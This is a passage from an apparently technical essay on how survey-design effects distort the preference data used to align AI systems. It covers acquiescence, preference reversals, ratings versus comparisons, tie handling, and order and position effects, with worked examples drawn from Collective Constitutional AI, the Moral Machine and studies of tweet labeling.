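The table leaves out a question about whether doctors keep the truth from patients. Answers to it were poor in every format, probably because patients can't know the answer, and the item-specific version did no better.

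The advantage is large, but some of it may have other causes. In the experiment on admitting immigrants, the item-specific question scored 0.85 to 0.89 in the main interview but 0.76 to 0.77 when a subgroup answered the same question again later. The later scores are a fairer comparison for the agree/disagree questions, which also came later. The two formats also differed in meaning. The item-specific question asked how many people to admit, from "many" to "none", while the agree/disagree statement was that the country should admit "more". Someone happy with a high current level could answer "many" and still disagree with "more".

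Acquiescence can't explain the whole loss of quality either. A steady habit of agreeing should lower validity, and validity was much lower for statements in both immigration experiments and the one about doctors. But in the job experiment, which used a scale from "not at all true" to "very true", validity was close to 1 in every format and the loss was in reliability. Saris and colleagues offer a second explanation: people don't know how to translate an opinion into a degree of agreement. Someone may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because they are unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, happy only 55% of the time, or always happy. Finer scales didn't help. For the effects of immigration, quality fell from about 0.45 with five points to between 0.21 and 0.32 with eleven.

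### A simple model

Suppose a share *a* of people always agree, and the rest agree with a statement at rate *p*, according to their views. Let *A* be observed agreement with the statement and *R* observed agreement with its reversal:

$$A = a + (1-a)p \qquad\qquad R = a + (1-a)(1-p)$$

With *a* = 0.15 and *p* = 0.60, 66% agree with the statement and 49% agree with its reversal. Either figure alone is misleading, but together they recover both unknowns. Adding the equations gives

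$$a = A + R - 1 \qquad\qquad p = \frac{1-R}{1-a}$$

so *a* = 0.66 + 0.49 − 1 = 0.15, and *p* = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60. People who always agree never disagree, so all the disagreement comes from people who are responding to the content. 51% disagree with the reversal and 34% disagree with the statement, and 51 is 60% of 85.

If there is a "Pass" button, *a* is agreement with the statement minus disagreement with the reversal, provided the same share of people pass on both. For the question about narrow defeats, that gives 80 − 52 = 28%. This estimate is probably too high, because someone who thinks accepting defeat is right but not obligatory could sincerely agree with both versions.

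The calculation requires a random split of the sample, a reversal that is exactly opposite in meaning, and the same share of automatic agreement with both versions. In the question about speeches against democracy, the reversal isn't exact. With 25% allowing them and 54% forbidding them, the formula gives *a* = −21%, which is impossible. Indifferent people who would say "no" to either version hid whatever acquiescence there was.

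Misreading causes the opposite error. Suppose nobody acquiesces and 90% support a statement, but one person in ten overlooks the "not" in the reversal. Then 18% agree with the reversal, and the formula gives 8% acquiescence instead of zero. The error is largest for very popular statements, which include many statements about AI.

Even when the formula works, *p* describes only the people who answered according to their views. The views of those who agree regardless remain unknown, and this group may change from one statement to the next. In the surveys of political claims, people acquiesced more when a claim suited their politics, so a value of *a* measured on one statement may not hold for another.

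### Votes on what AI should do

Klingefjord and colleagues list six statements that Collective Constitutional AI put forward as shared values, and the effect of reversing the wording would vary a good deal among them. No one would defend the reverse of "The AI should always do the right thing", so agreement is probably sincere but tells a developer almost nothing. People might reject "The AI should be fun" because they want a serious assistant or because they think whether it should be fun depends on the conversation. A voter who supports advice from an AI has to disagree with "The AI should not give advice", and Saris and colleagues note that people make more mistakes when they must disagree with a negative statement.

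Acquiescence could easily push a statement over a fixed cutoff. If 83% of each opinion group actually supports a statement, its group-aware consensus is 0.83 × 0.83 = 0.69, below the 0.723 that Collective Constitutional AI required. If 15% of people in each group agree with every statement regardless of content, observed agreement rises to 86% and the score to 0.73, which is above the cutoff. But the team chose its cutoff to obtain a certain number of principles. If acquiescence raised every statement's score in the same way, the team would have used a lower cutoff without it and ended up with nearly the same list.

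The list changes when acquiescence is stronger for some statements than for others. Suppose one statement has 83% real support and 5% automatic agreement, and another has 80% and 30%. The first scores 0.70 and fails, while the second scores 0.74 and passes despite having less real support. If people agree automatically because they are making little effort, the second statement is probably one they find hard to assess. A plausible example from the same list is that AI should "rectify historical injustices and systemic biases in its decision-making algorithms", which many voters would need some time to think through.

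Acquiescence could also affect the opinion groups, because Pol.is forms them from people's voting patterns. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that acquiescence can create a false dimension in questionnaire data, made up of the negatively worded items. On Pol.is, two groups that appear to disagree about AI might differ partly in how readily they click "Agree".

Importance ratings are less prone to acquiescence than agree/disagree statements. "How important is it that an AI protects your privacy?" is an item-specific question, since the answers run from unimportant to important. A set of these questions can still be one-sided if every item is something good. Someone who rates honesty, safety and privacy all between 90 and 100 may care deeply about all three or may have dragged every slider to the right. Adding a few items that conflict with the others would help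 distinguish these cases. For example, a participant who gives 95 both to checking facts carefully and to answering instantly without checking has probably not thought about either.

### "Became wiser", asked in one direction

Moral Graph Elicitation draws an arrow between two values when a majority of participants say that a story's character became wiser. If 15% of participants say yes to everything, an arrow needs a yes from only about 41% of the others, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 is about 0.50.

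GPT-4 groups values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, picks a direction, and writes a story about someone moving from one value to the other. The procedure doesn't include a matching story about the opposite move. In the case study, participants agreed that a parent who moves from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser, because curiosity is a better route to the sense of achievement that discipline was meant to produce. It would be just as easy to write the reverse story, in which a parent who has always followed a child's enthusiasms sees each one fade after a month and realizes that curiosity never grows into achievement without discipline.

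An experimenter could show each version to a random half of the participants. If 70% said yes to the first story and 20% to the second, the arrow would have good support. If the figures were 70% and 65%, the arrow would mostly reflect the direction GPT-4 chose. That result wouldn't prove acquiescence, because both moves can be real gains for different parents and a persuasive story can win people over by itself. For the same reasons, the formula for *a* doesn't apply here. Stories in which the character clearly goes wrong would measure acquiescence better. If a parent gives up on curiosity and starts humiliating the child, participants who answer "yes, wiser" are very unlikely to have considered the question.

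Klingefjord and colleagues report that their graph of 100 arrows contains only one small cycle, meaning a loop in which A is wiser than B, B is wiser than C, and C is wiser than A. They take this as a sign that participants' judgments were coherent. But a cycle can form only if the proposed moves include one. If GPT-4 consistently proposed moves toward the same kinds of values, participants who said yes to every story would produce a graph with no cycles.

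There is some evidence that these participants did not approve of everything. In another step, they picked from a set of values cards the ones that would be wise to apply to their chosen question, and left more than 60% unselected. But they selected cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalize well, though the same result would appear if people paid little attention to whether a card fit the question. Picking from a set is also less prone to acquiescence than answering yes or no to each item, so this step is only weak evidence about whether acquiescence affected the "wiser" votes. The study's satisfaction scores, which later count as evidence for the method, are themselves ratings of agreement.

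### Why a comparison avoids the problem

The question "Which response is better, A or B?" has no answer that counts as agreement. People who want to please the researcher or finish quickly have to do so another way, such as by always choosing the response on the left. Showing the responses in random order prevents this habit from favoring either one.

Comparing two responses protects against acquiescence only if the question is worded so that agreeing doesn't consistently favor one of them. Suppose a developer asks "Is response A better than response B?" about two equally good responses. If 15% of people always say yes and the rest split evenly, A wins 57.5% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it 0.3 higher than B. Naming the two responses in random order removes this lead, although the automatic answers still add random noise.

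This difference between the formats can look like a difference in values. Suppose 60% of people want AI to give its own opinion when asked, and the share is the same among those who always agree with statements. If nothing else influences their answers, 60% choose a reply with an opinion over one without. If the same people vote on "AI should give its opinion when asked", 66% agree. If they vote on the reversal, 51% disagree. The value statements therefore seem to show six points more support for opinionated AI than the comparisons, or nine points less, depending on which version the researcher wrote.

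### Remedies and their costs

Reversed statements are the most direct remedy, because they let researchers measure acquiescence as well as correct for it, but they split the votes on each statement between two versions. Collective Constitutional AI collected an average of about 139 votes for each of its 275 statements. If half of those went to each version, an estimate of 15% acquiescence on a single statement would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Averaging over 50 statements would reduce the margin to two or three points, which is enough to detect a general problem but not to identify the statements it affects.

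Writing the reversals also takes work, and they produce less reliable answers. In the experiment about doctors, statements with "rarely" had a reliability of about 0.45, compared with 0.59 for the same statements with "usually". Saris and colleagues add that such items tire people, which can make their answers to later questions worse.

In a balanced set, each person sees statements on both sides of an issue, and the researcher combines the answers into one score. Someone who agrees with everything then gets a score in the middle. Saris and colleagues object that there is no reason to think these people hold moderate views. For a developer, mistaking someone for a moderate may still do less harm than mistaking them for a strong supporter, but balancing helps only when answers are combined. Collective Constitutional AI accepted or rejected each statement separately, so a balanced pool would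 not have corrected the result for any individual statement.

Within-person centering corrects for acquiescence without new questions. The researcher subtracts each person's average answer from all of that person's answers. *Measuring single constructs by single items* describes this as one of two well-established corrections; the other removes the average statistically during the analysis. Someone who rates honesty, privacy and humor at 95, 90 and 85 ends up with 5, 0 and −5. So does someone who rates them at 55, 50 and 45, although the second person seems to care much less about all three. If every item is something good, centering removes real enthusiasm together with acquiescence. Centering has another drawback on Pol.is, where participants cast about 38 votes each and so saw different statements. A high rate of agreement there may mean only that someone saw good ones.

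More elaborate statistics may not solve this. Random intercept item factor analysis adds a term for each person's general tendency to choose high or low answers, but *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* concludes that the method doesn't recover people's true scores.

Saris and colleagues recommend item-specific questions wherever possible. For example, "The AI should not give advice" could become "How often should an AI give medical advice when a user asks for it?", with answers from "never" to "always". This removes the agree button and gives the developer much more information. But every question then needs its own set of answers, which is hard to combine with a platform where members of the public write the statements and everyone votes with the same three buttons.

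A platform could keep the participants' own sentences by showing voters two opposing ones, such as "AI should give its opinion when asked" and "AI should keep its opinions to itself", and asking which is closer to their view. Someone would have to find or write the pairs, and voters who agree with each sentence in different situations would need a way to say so.

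## Judging one item or choosing between two

Replacing an "Agree" button with a choice between two opposing statements avoids acquiescence, but it can also change which statement people favor. A person can score X above Y when judging each alone and still choose Y over X, which psychologists call a preference reversal. This matters here because people usually judge value statements one at a time and AI responses in pairs.

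### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students saw pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

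Anyone who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But when students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time, whereas when they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. Students chose the safe bet in 51% of cases but put the higher price on it in only 12%. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not their prices later contradicted them, so they weren't simply indifferent.

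Real money reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Fourteen students played the bets for cash after several chances to reconsider, and the two rates were 56% and 11%. One student chose the safe bet three times, priced it at 400 points each time, and priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

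Their explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In another experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, a larger prize in the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's but did not affect choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

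A choice can also favor whichever feature people consider most important. In 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic compared choice with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally attractive. Suppose one AI response scores 90 for accuracy and 50 for clarity, and another scores 70 for accuracy. A labeler says the second response would need a clarity score of 80 to be just as good. The labeler should then prefer the second response if its clarity is 85, but might still pick the more accurate one when asked to choose. Tversky and his colleagues called this the prominence effect.

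*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the effect to the goal of the task, arguing that people give the main feature more weight when trying to tell options apart than when trying to make them equal, as in matching. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, judgments on rating scales fall between choice and matching in how much weight they give the main feature. If that holds for AI responses, a reward model trained on comparisons should put more weight on the quality labelers consider most important than one trained on ratings would.

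### Side by side or one at a time

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time, so the reversal could come from the type of answer or from the number of bets shown. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the type of answer the same and changed only how many options people saw. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more. The difference between the two groups who saw only one was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the change from joint to separate evaluation was clear.

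Hsee argues that this happens because some features are hard to judge in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. A second dictionary gives them a standard for the number of entries. Hsee used this idea to predict a reversal in the salaries students would offer two job candidates. When students saw the candidates separately, they offered more to the one with excellent grades and 10 programs in an obscure computer language than to the one with mediocre grades and 70 programs. The order reversed when they saw the candidates together. Students also reported a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than of what the number of programs meant.

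Separate evaluation can lead to plain mistakes. In a later study, Hsee (1998) found that people judging sets of dishes separately valued 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, they valued the larger one more. But joint evaluation isn't always the better guide. Hsee describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and colleagues in which people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbor. Side by side, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbor to $500 each. Separately, most rated the equal split higher, since it is easier to tell that a split is fair than that $600 is a good settlement. People might regret the first answer if they care about fairness, or the second if they think envy is petty.

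*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people favored riskier gambles when they evaluated them separately, whether they were choosing or setting a price, and safer ones when they saw them side by side. Part of the original reversal may therefore come from seeing one gamble at a time.

An AI response about a drug could easily produce the same pattern. A labeler who sees only a friendly response listing four side effects may rate it highly, without knowing that the drug has nine. A blunter response that lists all nine would win a side-by-side comparison. Since users normally see only one response, separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better, while comparisons reveal more about completeness. The trade-offs of a value statement are usually the hardest part to judge when it appears alone. "AI should protect people's privacy" sounds good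 by itself, and voters may think about what it rules out only when they see it next to "AI should warn someone's family if that person is in danger".

### Rating and ranking the same values

Survey researchers face a similar choice between having people rate each value separately and having them rank the values against one another. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared the two methods using a split ballot in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey. Overall, the values came out in much the same order under both methods, but the relationships among them differed.

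*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, describes how parents judged 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. One group of 655 parents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. Another 318 rated every quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". The two groups' average orderings correlated at 0.97, and honesty came first in both. But the rating group readily called many qualities extremely important. A quarter gave neatness the top rating, while only 6% of the ranking group put it among their top three.

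The ratings of all 13 qualities were positively correlated. Self-direction qualities, such as curiosity and good judgment, formed one cluster, and conformity qualities, such as obedience and good manners, formed another. The correlation between the clusters was 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. In the rankings, self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single scale. A researcher could conclude from the ratings that parents who want curious children also want obedient ones, and from the rankings that parents must favor one or the other.

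Some of this is arithmetic. If everyone ranks *k* values from 1 to *k*, each person's ranks add up to *k*(*k* + 1)/2, which is 6 for three values and 91 for thirteen. A total that never changes can't vary together with anything, so for each rank *R*ᵢ

$$\text{Var}(R_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{Cov}(R_i, R_j) = 0$$

The variance is positive, so the covariances with the other ranks must add up to a negative number. If all the ranks vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is

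$$\bar{\rho} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This average correlation is −1 for two values, −0.5 for three and −0.08 for thirteen, whatever people believe. Even in a long list, where the average is close to zero, the negative correlations can concentrate between groups of values. If twelve values form two groups of six, with an average correlation of 0.2 inside each group, the average correlation between the groups must be −0.33. Parents who wanted both curiosity and obedience couldn't show it by ranking.

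The parents' partial ranking has the same property, because every parent puts one item at the top, one at the bottom and a fixed number at each level in between. Ratings centered within each person also have it, because they always add up to zero, and this can make values look more opposed than they are.

The positive correlations among ratings aren't trustworthy either, because some parents use the top of the scale for everything, which makes every pair of qualities look related. *The Measurement of Values for Children* favors rankings for this reason and because they were more closely related to parents' backgrounds. Education, income, occupation, race and religion together accounted for 44% of the variation in the self-direction scale built from rankings, against 27% for a comparable scale built from ratings. This is evidence that the rankings measured something real, though the single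 scale fitted the ranking data rather poorly.

Other researchers disagreed. An earlier comparison by William Rankin and Joel Grube had found that ratings predicted other answers somewhat better, while rankings were slightly more stable over time. Researchers had hoped that correlations would stay the same whatever the format, so Krosnick and Alwin returned to the 1980 data in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* to look for the cause of the discrepancy. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, by Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), later reported further evidence that ratings are more valid.

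The better format depends on what the AI developer needs to decide. A rating is the natural way to find out whether a value belongs in a constitution, because a participant can approve of every value on the list or none. If the developer needs to know what the AI should do when honesty conflicts with kindness, two ratings of 95 don't help. A ranking or a choice would help, but it can't show whether the person cares about both values or neither. A pairwise comparison of responses has the same limitation because it is a ranking of two items.

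### Ratings and comparisons of AI responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested both formats on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the pairs and answered "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by checking which response scored higher. These preferences differed from the pairwise answers 59% of the time.

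That figure overstates the conflict. In most of the inconsistent cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs.

Since different people did the two tasks, the conflict could also reflect differences between the people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having 33 graduate students do both tasks on the same material, at different times and in a different order. The material was 720 conversations from Anthropic's RLHF data, each with two possible responses. In one task the students rated responses from 1 to 5, and in the other they picked the better response or "none".

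| Labelers | Same verdict in both formats | Tie in one format only | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, different people for each format (Bansal and colleagues) | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 (Bansal and colleagues) | 42% | 49% | 9% |
| Students, same people in both formats (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | 60% | 28% | 12% |

A person who contradicts themselves in 12% of cases may be reacting to the format or may just be inconsistent. Neither study had people repeat the task in the same format, so we can't tell how much of the conflict the format caused. Bansal and colleagues did compare one crowdworker's choices with the majority of three others in the same format. Agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scoring the two formats against each other in the same way gives 63.1%. But each format's verdict combined three people's answers, which should have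 made agreement higher, so the format probably had some effect.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. Their results also support a milder reading, that the format mattered less than who was answering. Corrected for chance, students' agreement with their own answers in the other format was 0.50, while their agreement with another student's answers in the same format was only 0.38 to 0.40. Agreement between students becomes the higher of the two after the researchers remove the items on which two students disagreed most, but removing those items is bound to raise it.

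They also found that pairs of students agreed about equally often in both formats, which does not support the common belief that comparisons produce better data. Most items that divided students in one format did not divide them in the other. With only two students per item, though, a single careless answer could make an item look divisive.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, close to Hsee's design, in which labelers saw both responses together and rated each on the same 1 to 7 scale as before. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings for 58% of pairs, about as often as the comparisons did. This suggests that seeing the other response matters at least as much as switching from scores to a choice, but again there is no repeat of the separate ratings to show how often they change when the format stays the same.

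It is less clear what labelers weigh differently when rating than when comparing. According to the paper's abstract, people rate dense responses higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons. But in one of the paper's examples, the people comparing responses preferred the denser one, while the people rating it marked it down for its density.

Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and one on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to new requests. When people compared these picks with responses from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. When people rated the responses one at a time, the ratings-trained model did better by less than a point. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

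AI labelers have these problems too. Bansal and colleagues found inconsistency of 50% even for GPT-4. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that the models it tested often had circular preferences, and that adding or removing an irrelevant alternative changed which of the others they preferred.

### When the preferred option is missing

People can also give a misleading answer because the option they want isn't offered. The best-known dispute about this concerns the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Millions of people chose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare in a crash that would kill the other. On average they favored the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status.

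Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for inequality. They randomly assigned 2,352 British and American adults to one of two versions of a simpler survey. In the forced version, 87.7% of people choosing between men and women saved the women. The other version added the option of treating both groups equally, which 97.9% chose for men and women and about 80% chose for children and elderly people. Bigman and Gray point out that a forced choice between Black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but no one would conclude from it that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

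Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) replied that the new option had an unfair advantage. The other two options specified whom the car would "kill", while the third was only for it to "treat" both groups equally. They suggested an equally accurate description: the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%, and for ignoring status 84.7%. But Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions. On one question, a majority (53.1%) now wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it. Bigman and Gray also recruited participants differently for the second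 study, so the wording may not explain the whole drop in support.

Awad and colleagues also argue that people in the original experiment could express a belief in equality. Every crash involved at least two differences, so someone who thought age irrelevant could decide by the number of victims instead. If most people had done that, age would have had no effect on the results. This is true, but it would be difficult for participants, who would have to apply a policy consistently across 13 crashes without anyone suggesting it.

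Their strongest evidence comes from an unpublished part of the Moral Machine, in which 585,531 users set a slider for each difference between victims and could choose the middle to show that the difference shouldn't matter. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and two other differences for which the crash choices had shown only weak preferences. For age, users still clearly favored the young on the sliders. The two methods conflicted only for status, where users favored high-status victims in their crash choices but equality on the sliders. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on their earlier choices, and this may have pulled the answers toward those choices.

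The two sides agree about gender and status more than their tone suggests. They differ about age, but a mild preference for saving children could explain both results. Someone with that preference may move a slider slightly toward saving children but reject a rule requiring cars to kill elderly people. On gender, the 87.7% seem mostly to have reported how they would break a tie. A reward model trained on those forced choices would score saving women 2.0 points above saving men, even though nearly everyone who had the option of treating them equally chose it.

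### Ties, "both bad" and "can't judge"

Labelers comparing AI responses face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they often call a tie when they can. Of the pairs that Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers compared, 31% ended in a tie, and Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had no clear preference 20% of the time. Anthropic's early interface had no tie option, so similar cases would have entered the data as a choice for one response.

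How a developer handles ties can change the reward model considerably. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers think two responses are equally good, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B.

| Treatment of the 60 ties | A's share | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 1.1 |
| Count each as half a win for A and half for B | 60% | 0.4 |
| Force a choice, and all 60 pick A because it is longer | 90% | 2.2 |

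Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training because the standard formula can't handle them. This removed 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons, along with the evidence that many pairs were close. Forcing a choice isn't safe either, because the Moral Machine results suggest that people often break ties in the same direction.

A tie button doesn't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. Suppose both responses to a question about medication recommend a dangerous dose, but one is slightly less dangerous. Labelers should choose that one, and the reward model correctly gives it the higher score, but nothing in the data marks it as unacceptable. A "both bad" button would record this. Asking separately whether each response is good enough to send would too, and it would also identify a bad response that beat a worse one.

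Labelers who can't judge a comparison need an "I don't know" option separate from a tie. Someone who doesn't know the programming language in a response has no basis for calling a tie, and counting their answer as one would pull the two scores together even if an expert could see that one program fails. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add "I don't know". However, tired labelers can use the option to skip hard questions, which may be the ones a developer most needs answered. Pol.is has a single "Pass / Unsure" option, so a pass could come from someone who doesn't understand a statement or from someone who understands it and doesn't care.

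None of these buttons helps when the response a labeler wants isn't on the screen. Suppose one response is an argument that abortion is wrong and the other is an argument that it isn't. A labeler who thinks a chatbot should present both sides can choose one, call a tie or reject both, but the developer can't learn from any of these answers what to produce instead. The same person could write "AI should present both sides of moral disputes" as a value statement. A developer who compared the labeler's choices with their value statements might then see a conflict, even though the labeler was never offered the response they had described.

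## The order of questions and the position of options

Even when people have every option they might want, their answers can depend on the order of the questions and the position of the options. In an order effect, an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. In a position effect, people choose an option more often because of its place in a list or on the screen. People's judgments can also drift over a long session, so that they judge the same item differently when it comes fortieth than when it comes first. For value statements, order effects and drift matter most, because the statements usually come in long sequences with the same buttons each time. Pairwise comparisons also come in long sequences, but they can have position effects too, because one response is placed first and the other second.

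### Earlier questions and early options

In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and randomly varied which man came first. Of the people asked about Clinton first, 50% called him honest, and of those asked about Gore first, 68% called him honest. Clinton's figure rose to 57% when he came second and Gore's fell to 60%, so the gap shrank from 18 points to three. Psychologists call this assimilation, because each judgment moved toward the other. A 1995 poll about Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole found the opposite effect, called contrast. Gingrich fell from 41% to 33% when he came second and Dole rose from 60% to 64%, so the gap widened from 19 points to 31. Both pairs were allies from the same party, so it would have been hard to predict which effect would occur.

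A statement that AI should discuss drugs openly could gain support if voters first see one about treating users as adults (assimilation) or one demanding that AI explain how to make drugs (contrast). An earlier item doesn't affect a pairwise comparison if it makes both responses look better by the same amount. But a series of dangerous responses could make labelers care less about mild risks and so change which response they choose.

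In 1987, Krosnick and Alwin tested whether an option's position in a list affects how often people choose it, using the General Social Survey's list of 13 qualities in a child. A random half of respondents saw the list in reverse. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the printed card, and this primacy effect was stronger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies. Krosnick and Alwin attribute the effect to satisficing, because people consider the first options most carefully. They expect a recency effect instead when an interviewer reads the list aloud, because the last options are the easiest to remember. Primacy could also affect the step of Moral Graph Elicitation in which participants select wise values from a set of cards, unless each participant sees the cards in a different order.

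### Layouts for labeling hate speech

The best evidence that question order affects AI training data comes from tweet labeling. In *Improving labeling through social science insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) varied how crowdworkers classified tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One layout showed all three categories on one screen. Another asked about hate speech first, then about offensive language only if the answer was no. A third asked about offensive language first, then about hate speech only if the answer was yes.

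Workers labeled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech on the single screen, 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The shares for offensive language were 40.0%, 35.4% and 33.8%, which leaves about 19%, 18% and 27% as neither. In both two-question layouts, workers chose the label that let them skip the second question (hate speech when that question came first, neither when it came second) more often than on the single screen, so some may have been trying to save a click. But when the hate speech question came second, workers also could not label a politely worded tweet as hateful without first calling it offensive, which could explain part of the difference.

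Kern and colleagues removed this problem by requiring both judgments for every tweet. They randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five layouts and collected three labels per layout for each of 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
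| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers gave each label least often when both were on the same screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. When workers went through all the tweets twice, they gave each label less often if it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired workers may have labeled the second round less well. It's also possible that an insult is less shocking the second time.

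They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. The model trained on single-screen labels recognized offensive language in new tweets with 77.2% accuracy, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other four, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. It scored lowest even on test labels from its own layout. This suggests that the single-screen labels were harder to learn from, perhaps because workers overlooked a box, and didn't just reflect a stricter standard that the model learned. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, with the single-screen model in the middle.

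This evidence is early and comes from one kind of content and a model far simpler than a chatbot. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) had seven large language models label the same tweets. When a model repeated the task in the same design, its two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (0.91 after correcting for chance), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Across comparable designs, the share of tweets labeled offensive varied more for AI labelers (a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points) than for people (3.3). The share labeled hate speech also varied more for AI labelers (5.1) than for people (2.7).

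The comparison isn't quite fair, because some AI designs put six tweets in one prompt and no human layout did anything similar. But the effects also differed in direction: asking for both labels together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by 6.0 points and raised the models' rate by 2.7. A developer who tests a layout on people can't assume that it will suit AI labelers. Reiter and colleagues trained no models on the new labels, so they couldn't check whether these larger differences would carry over to trained models.

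### Contrast and drift within a session

Earlier items can also affect how annotators label later ones. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), slides on the first tweet experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues report that workers labeled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet, but only 33% of the time after a more hateful one. They call this "some evidence" of an order effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator similarly reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

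Drift depends on how many items a worker has already labeled, not on what those items were. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that workers became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. Showing the items in random order keeps drift from affecting some items more than others, since each appears early for some workers and late for others. But it doesn't correct the overall rate at which workers apply these labels, which matters if a developer uses them to decide how much content a model should refuse.

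Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing or stressful labeling work could also shift pairwise choices. Independent changes in each labeler's mood would add only random noise, but if most labelers grew exhausted in the same way and began to favor, say, warm and reassuring responses, the error would be systematic. They propose tests of this hypothesis but report no measured effect.

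### A position term in the choice formula

The Bradley-Terry formula can include a position effect by adding a constant *d* to the score of whichever response comes first. If A is first, then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B) + d)}}$$

and if A is second, *d* is subtracted instead. With *d* = 0.4, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time. A developer who always put the new model's response first would therefore find an improvement where there was none.

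Random placement prevents this, since each model's responses come first about half the time. But *d* still affects the individual choices. Suppose A is better by 0.5, so it would win 62.2% of the time without a position effect.

| Position effect *d* | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Gap a standard reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 0.50 |
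| 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
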